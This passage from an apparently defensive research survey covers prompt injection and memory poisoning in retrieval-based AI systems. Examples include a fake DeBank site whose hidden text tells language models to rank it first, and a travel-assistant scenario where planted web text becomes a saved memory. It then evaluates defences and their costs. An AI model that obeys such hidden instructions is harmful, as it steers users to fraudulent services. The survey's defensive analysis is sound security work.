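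The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden text with instructions for language models to rank it first in searches about DeBank, which makes this campaign the closest to the reranker attacks described earlier. If a search product passed that page to a reranker built on a language model, the reranker's input would include those instructions.

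Zscaler gave the models the text of the pages directly and asked which addresses were trustworthy, so the test didn't involve a search system finding or ranking pages. None of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when the official one was among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when the official one was missing but other sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

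Zscaler concludes that the attack's effect depends heavily on context and that a known-good page helps protect against it. This is plausible, and Luo and colleagues' experiments with competing sources suggest the same. But Zscaler's comparison is between zero models and one model out of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. If the conclusion is right, a retriever that misses the official page does harm even when it has no part in the attack.

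Zscaler's own products now detect signs of these campaigns. Its report describes no response from the companies whose models failed the tests.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant

A widely reported account of memory poisoning from August 2026 describes a constructed scenario. It appears in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post by Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint. In the scenario, a company's travel assistant searches for advice and opens a web page with hidden text that presents a fake agency as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the agency.

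The scenario depends on retrieval twice, first when a web search finds the page and again when the assistant retrieves the saved note. No real product performed either step. Faizan describes the example as "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario" and includes a short program that simulates it. The program contains no language model. It finds the planted claims with text patterns written to match them, and its keyword list for retrieving memories includes the fake agency's name. The program illustrates the mechanism, but it can't show how often a real agent would save or retrieve such a note.

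Other descriptions of the work made stronger claims. A marketing page from Forcepoint has the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, published on 9 August, states that the attack has already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's post describes no test on any of them. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), an article for businesses, was still citing the warning in November. The risk is real, but the laboratory tests on working agents are much better evidence for it than Faizan's post.

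### Why reports rarely identify the stage that failed

The table sorts the cases by the strength of the evidence and by what is known about the retriever's part.

| Case | Type of evidence | What selected the planted text | The retriever's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstrated in a live product | Copilot's search of company data | Probably matched similar text |
| Slack AI | Demonstrated in a live product | Slack AI's search of messages | Probably matched similar text |
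| ChatGPT search, Guardian test | Demonstrated in a live product | Not established | Unknown |
| ChatGPT search, Tenable | Demonstrated in a live product | Bing | Matched keywords |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Seen in use | The user's click | Bypassed |
| Fake Python library | Seen in use | Web search, if an agent found the page | Keyword matching intended; not tested |
| Fake DeBank site | Seen in use | Web search, if an agent found the page | Bypassed in Zscaler's test |
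| Forcepoint's travel assistant | Constructed scenario | Web search, then memory | No real retriever |

None of the accounts shows a retriever interpreting an instruction from the user or a document. This is weak evidence that instruction-following retrievers and rerankers are safe, because incident reports are a poor way to detect failures in these systems.

An overall success rate doesn't show which stage stopped the failed attempts, and the accounts of EchoLeak and Slack AI don't give a rate at all. They show that the attack can work, which means only that no stage blocks it every time.

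Outside researchers also can't see the intermediate steps. Aim Labs had to guess how Copilot searched, and PromptArmor had to infer from an answer that the model had read a message it didn't cite. The vendor can record the candidates and their order but has little reason to publish that record.

Official advisories contain even less detail. In the vulnerability record for EchoLeak, Microsoft says only that "command injection" in Copilot allowed an attacker to disclose information. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a 4 June 2026 advisory on another Copilot flaw, uses nearly the same wording. Microsoft had already fixed that flaw and reported no exploitation. Customers had nothing to install, so they didn't need to know which component had failed. The EchoLeak record has fields for the product, the type of weakness and the severity, but none for the stage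 of a retrieval pipeline.

The failures most specific to instruction-following may never be recorded as incidents. If a developer asks for official documentation and gets an answer based on a forum post, she may not notice, and if she does, she will probably treat it as just a bad answer. Nobody has stolen anything, so there is no vulnerability to disclose. Security researchers look for data theft and fraudulent payments, which happen at the end of the pipeline.

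To attribute an incident to one of these components, a vendor would need the instruction the retriever received and the same kind of stage-by-stage record as the end-to-end tests described earlier.

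## Which defences act at the retrieval stage, and what do they cost?

A deployer can apply defences before a document enters the corpus, when the system selects documents for the generator, or when an agent decides whether to search. Each defence can remove useful evidence, slow the system down or make its answers less helpful. Researchers have tested only some of them.

| Measure | Where it acts | Evidence |
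|---|---|---|
| Controlling who can add documents | Ingestion | Recommended practice |
| Screening files for hidden text | Ingestion | Experiment on synthetic PDFs |
| Removing a bad source from the index | Ingestion | Sound practice, no experiment |
| Scoring candidates for signs of an attack | Selection | Experiment with older retrievers |
| Detecting injected text | Selection | Experiment on product listings |
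| Blocking unsafe queries or documents | The agent's searches | Experiments with small models |
| Training the agent to search safely | The agent's searches | Experiments with small models |

### Deciding what enters the corpus

Source control means limiting who can add or edit documents and recording where each one came from. Unlike a detector, it doesn't depend on what the planted text contains, because an attacker who can't write to the corpus can't poison it. It also makes some instructions much easier to enforce. When the developer asks for official documentation, a filter on a "source" field can remove forum posts before the system compares any vectors. This only works if someone has filled in the field correctly.

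Excluding text from strangers can remove useful information. The forum post may be the only page that describes the developer's problem. Some products also can't work without such text. EchoLeak arrived by email, and an assistant that answers questions about an employee's inbox has to search email from outside the company. It could search outside email separately from confidential files, but it would then do worse on questions that need both.

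OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks "vector and embedding weaknesses" ninth of ten in its latest list for language-model applications and prompt injection first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) based the list partly on thousands of real incidents. The previous edition's entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves vectors, which can let someone inject harmful content, manipulate outputs or read sensitive information. To address these flaws, the security company Cobalt recommends access controls, validation of data and sources, and data classification in *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*.

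This advice is reasonable, but its inclusion in a list of risks isn't evidence of how well it works. No published experiment appears to measure how much source control reduces attacks on retrieval. Source control should stop most outsiders, but do much less against an insider or someone who has taken over an employee's account.

### Text that a reader cannot see

A PDF can contain text that a program extracts but a person never sees. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tests a detector that combines the extracted words with features of the file's structure, such as where and how the file places text on the page. It doesn't directly compare the extracted text with what the page shows, which would be an obvious check.

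In a test on 2,919 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions, the detector found 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. Prompt Guard, a small model from Meta that detects injected instructions, received only the extracted text and found about a quarter of the injected files. Models that used only the structure also did much worse than the detector, which combines text and structure. Converting PDFs to plain text before screening them therefore discards useful evidence.

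One text-only classifier scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted the result after finding that the classifier relied partly on markers left by the way they built the dataset. They removed those markers before training their own detector. They also paired each injected file with a harmless one made from the same document, and the detector scored the injected file higher in all 973 pairs.

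The PDFs were all synthetic, one page long and made from 14 templates, so real files could be harder. In further tests, the team left whole families of hiding methods out of the training data. The detector still did well on several of these families, but for one it ranked the injected file above its twin only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

The main drawback would be false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, a company with 100,000 clean PDFs would have to review or reject about 4,000 of them. The real rate could be higher, because many scanned documents have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and the benchmark contains no scanned documents. Screening for hidden text also doesn't detect false claims in visible text.

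### Withdrawing a bad source

Deleting a planted file from a shared drive doesn't stop a retriever from returning its text if the index still holds that text and its vectors.

With a bi-encoder, the deployer can usually delete a bad document's vectors without rebuilding the index, because the other vectors don't change. This works only if the index records which source each chunk came from. Otherwise, rebuilding from a clean copy of the corpus is safer. If the deployer suspects that the retriever's weights are compromised, they have to re-encode the whole corpus with a clean model, which means 8.8 million passages for a corpus the size of MS MARCO.

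Copies of planted text are harder to find because a summary, a saved answer or an agent's note may repeat the text without naming its source. In the memory experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents sometimes wrote new notes that contained the planted instruction, so deleting the first note would not have removed it. No published study appears to test how completely deployers remove a bad source.

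### Scoring candidates before the generator reads them

Retrieval already drops some attacked documents by accident. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested a deliberate filter at the same point. For each query, the system retrieves 100 candidates and gives each a risk score

$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)$$

where $r$ is the candidate's relevance to the query, $a$ measures signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords, and $i$ measures how much the text resembles an instruction. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and the $\beta$s are weights learned from examples. The products $ar$ and $ir$ let a warning sign count differently when the document is highly relevant. The system skips every candidate whose score is above a threshold and continues down the ranking until it has ten documents.

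The team set the threshold so that the filter removed at most 0.5% of clean candidates in a calibration set. They tested it on 300 queries about scientific claims, with four kinds of attack page for each query. One of the three retrievers was latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that derives vectors from word counts, and another combined LSA with BM25.

| Retriever | Attack page admitted, no filter | Attack page admitted, with filter | nDCG@10 on clean corpus, no filter | nDCG@10 on clean corpus, with filter |
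|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| BM25 and LSA | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 | 0.459 |
| LSA | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 | 0.299 |

The filter kept out most of the attack pages and barely lowered average search quality. On the test queries it removed 0.59–0.65% of clean candidates, or roughly one in 160, which was slightly more than the target. Zhou and colleagues point out that even with a low average, the filter could keep removing a single publisher's pages.

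Combining the signals seems to have kept the loss in ranking quality small. A filter based only on signs of search manipulation admitted 14.4% of attack pages on average, about the same as the full filter, but lowered nDCG@10 by 0.111. One based only on resemblance to an instruction lowered it by just 0.007 but admitted 41.7%. The three filters didn't remove equal shares of clean documents, though, so the comparison is rough, and the study can't show whether the product terms helped.

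All four kinds of attack page also appeared in the training data, and the team wrote the pages before the final test without adapting them to the filter. An attack designed to evade the filter could do better. The study didn't include any modern embedding models, including instruction-following ones.

It also does not show that the filter prevents harm. In a follow-up with two small generators, the filter removed the attack page from 83 of 104 contexts. But the team confirmed no case in which a generator carried out the planted task even without the filter, so the follow-up could not show a reduction in successful attacks.

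### How many alarms are real?

Yin and colleagues tested detectors on the seven attacks from their product-search experiment, starting with three that anyone can download: Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and a newer version of Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard was good at detecting two of the attacks but caught almost none of the others. Llama Guard did fairly well on only one, and Qwen3Guard did well on none. All three usually missed the two attacks that succeeded most often end to end.

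The failure of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard isn't very surprising, because they are general safety models built to detect harmful content, and a paragraph praising an impact wrench isn't harmful in that sense.

The team then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real, with recall $R$, the share of attacked documents that set off an alarm:

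$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector's F1 is 100% only if it finds every attacked listing and raises no false alarms. The fine-tuned detector averaged an F1 of 96.9% when half of the listings were attacked. When about one in ten listings was attacked, as in a list of ten search results with one attacked product, its average F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of its alarms were false.

Much of this drop comes from the base rate, the share of documents that are attacked. The balanced results imply that the detector caught about 97% of attacked listings and wrongly flagged about 2.8% of clean ones. Suppose those rates stay the same and there are 1,000 attacked listings:

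- With 1,000 clean listings, there are 970 real alarms and 28 false ones, so 3% of alarms are false and F1 is about 97%.
- With 9,000 clean listings, there are 970 real alarms and 252 false ones, so 21% of alarms are false and F1 is about 87%.

The detector hasn't changed, but there are nine times as many clean listings to flag by mistake. Yin and colleagues attribute all of the increase in false alarms to this imbalance. It explains most of the increase, but it predicts a figure of 21%, and the observed figure is 29%. The difference may arise because clean products that rank highly look more like attacks, or because some attacked listings never reached the list, which would make them somewhat rarer than one in ten.

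In most real corpora, attacked documents are probably much rarer than that. If one document in 1,000 is attacked and the error rates stay the same, about 97% of alarms will be false. Automatically removing every flagged document would also cause about a quarter of ordinary searches to lose at least one good document, assuming ten clean results per search and independent errors. Unlike the SearchInject study, this one didn't measure how removal would change the quality of the results.

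The test used new queries but the same seven attacks as the training data, so it shows that a small model can learn patterns these attacks share, but not that the detector would catch a new kind of attack. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that none of the defences they tested reliably kept their planted documents from being retrieved.

A deployer can also choose a reranker that is less likely to follow injected instructions, such as one of the older encoder-decoder models. This could limit the damage from a document that a detector misses, but it wouldn't stop a false document that contains no instructions.

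### Harmful requests: block, filter or train?

Attack detectors don't help when the harmful request comes from the user. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a different work from Dong and colleagues' test of the same name, compares three responses. The first skips any search whose query looks unsafe. The second removes unsafe documents from the results. The third trains the agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to ordinary questions, safe and helpful responses to harmful requests, and safe search queries, while penalising unsafe queries.

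The table gives results for an agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first row shows the agent trained only to answer questions correctly, and the two filters were added to that agent. RRB and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, while the requests in WildTeaming are disguised, for example as role-play. A language model judged whether each response was harmful and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

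| Agent | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Helpfulness, RRB | Helpfulness, WildTeaming | TriviaQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 | 2.88 | 54.9% |
| Unsafe queries blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 2.49 | 2.66 | 54.6% |
| Unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 2.53 | 2.82 | 55.1% |
| Trained for safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 2.16 | 54.9% |

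Blocking and filtering barely changed the rates of harmful output. An agent can still answer from its own knowledge after a blocked search, and harmless documents on the topic can also weaken its refusals. Training worked much better and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, but it made the safe responses to disguised requests less helpful.

Training seems to have worked partly by changing when the agent searched. On StrongREJECT, the share of requests that led to a search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. The benefit also depended on the model. After training, the 3-billion-parameter version still gave harmful responses to 14–15% of the plain requests and 48.9% of the disguised ones.

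*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two models and added its own training method. The method explores many ways an agent's searches could lead to a harmful answer, finds the first risky step in each, and trains the agent to prefer a safer action there. The harmful rates below are averages over the same three sets of requests, and the accuracy figures are averages over three sets of ordinary questions.

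| Agent | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 52.1% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| Unsafe queries blocked | 43.5% | 28.7% | 20.5% | 29.2% |
| Unsafe documents removed | 45.4% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| SafeSearch training | 20.0% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| COMPASS training | 18.0% | 35.3% | 14.6% | 34.1% |

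COMPASS had the lowest harmful rate on both models. On Llama, the query filter beat SafeSearch, so training isn't always better than blocking. Both training methods also trained the agents on ordinary questions, so the agents' higher accuracy isn't a benefit of safety training alone.

The two studies disagree sharply about how safe SafeSearch makes the Qwen agent. Zhan and colleagues, who developed it, report figures that average 1.4% harmful responses, while Shen and colleagues measured 20.0%, or 29.2% with Qwen3-Max as the judge. One possible reason is that Zhan and colleagues used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reward the agent in training and to score it afterwards, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge. Shen and colleagues may also have reproduced the training imperfectly, and because they were proposing a rival method, they had little incentive to get the best out of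 SafeSearch. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, COMPASS still did better than SafeSearch, but 24.9% of its responses were harmful.

Filtering also slowed the agent down, because another model had to check each query or document. The largest slowdown was on RRB, where a run took 11.6 times as long. Shen and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter model for the checks, so a smaller one should reduce the delay. Training requires extra computation before deployment instead of during each run. COMPASS took about 22 hours of GPU time and SafeSearch about 175. Deployers who use an agent through a commercial service usually can't retrain it this way.

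Both teams trained the agent but did not change the retriever, which was BM25 searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Neither study therefore shows how much harder the agent's task becomes when a better retriever searches a corpus with more harmful material.
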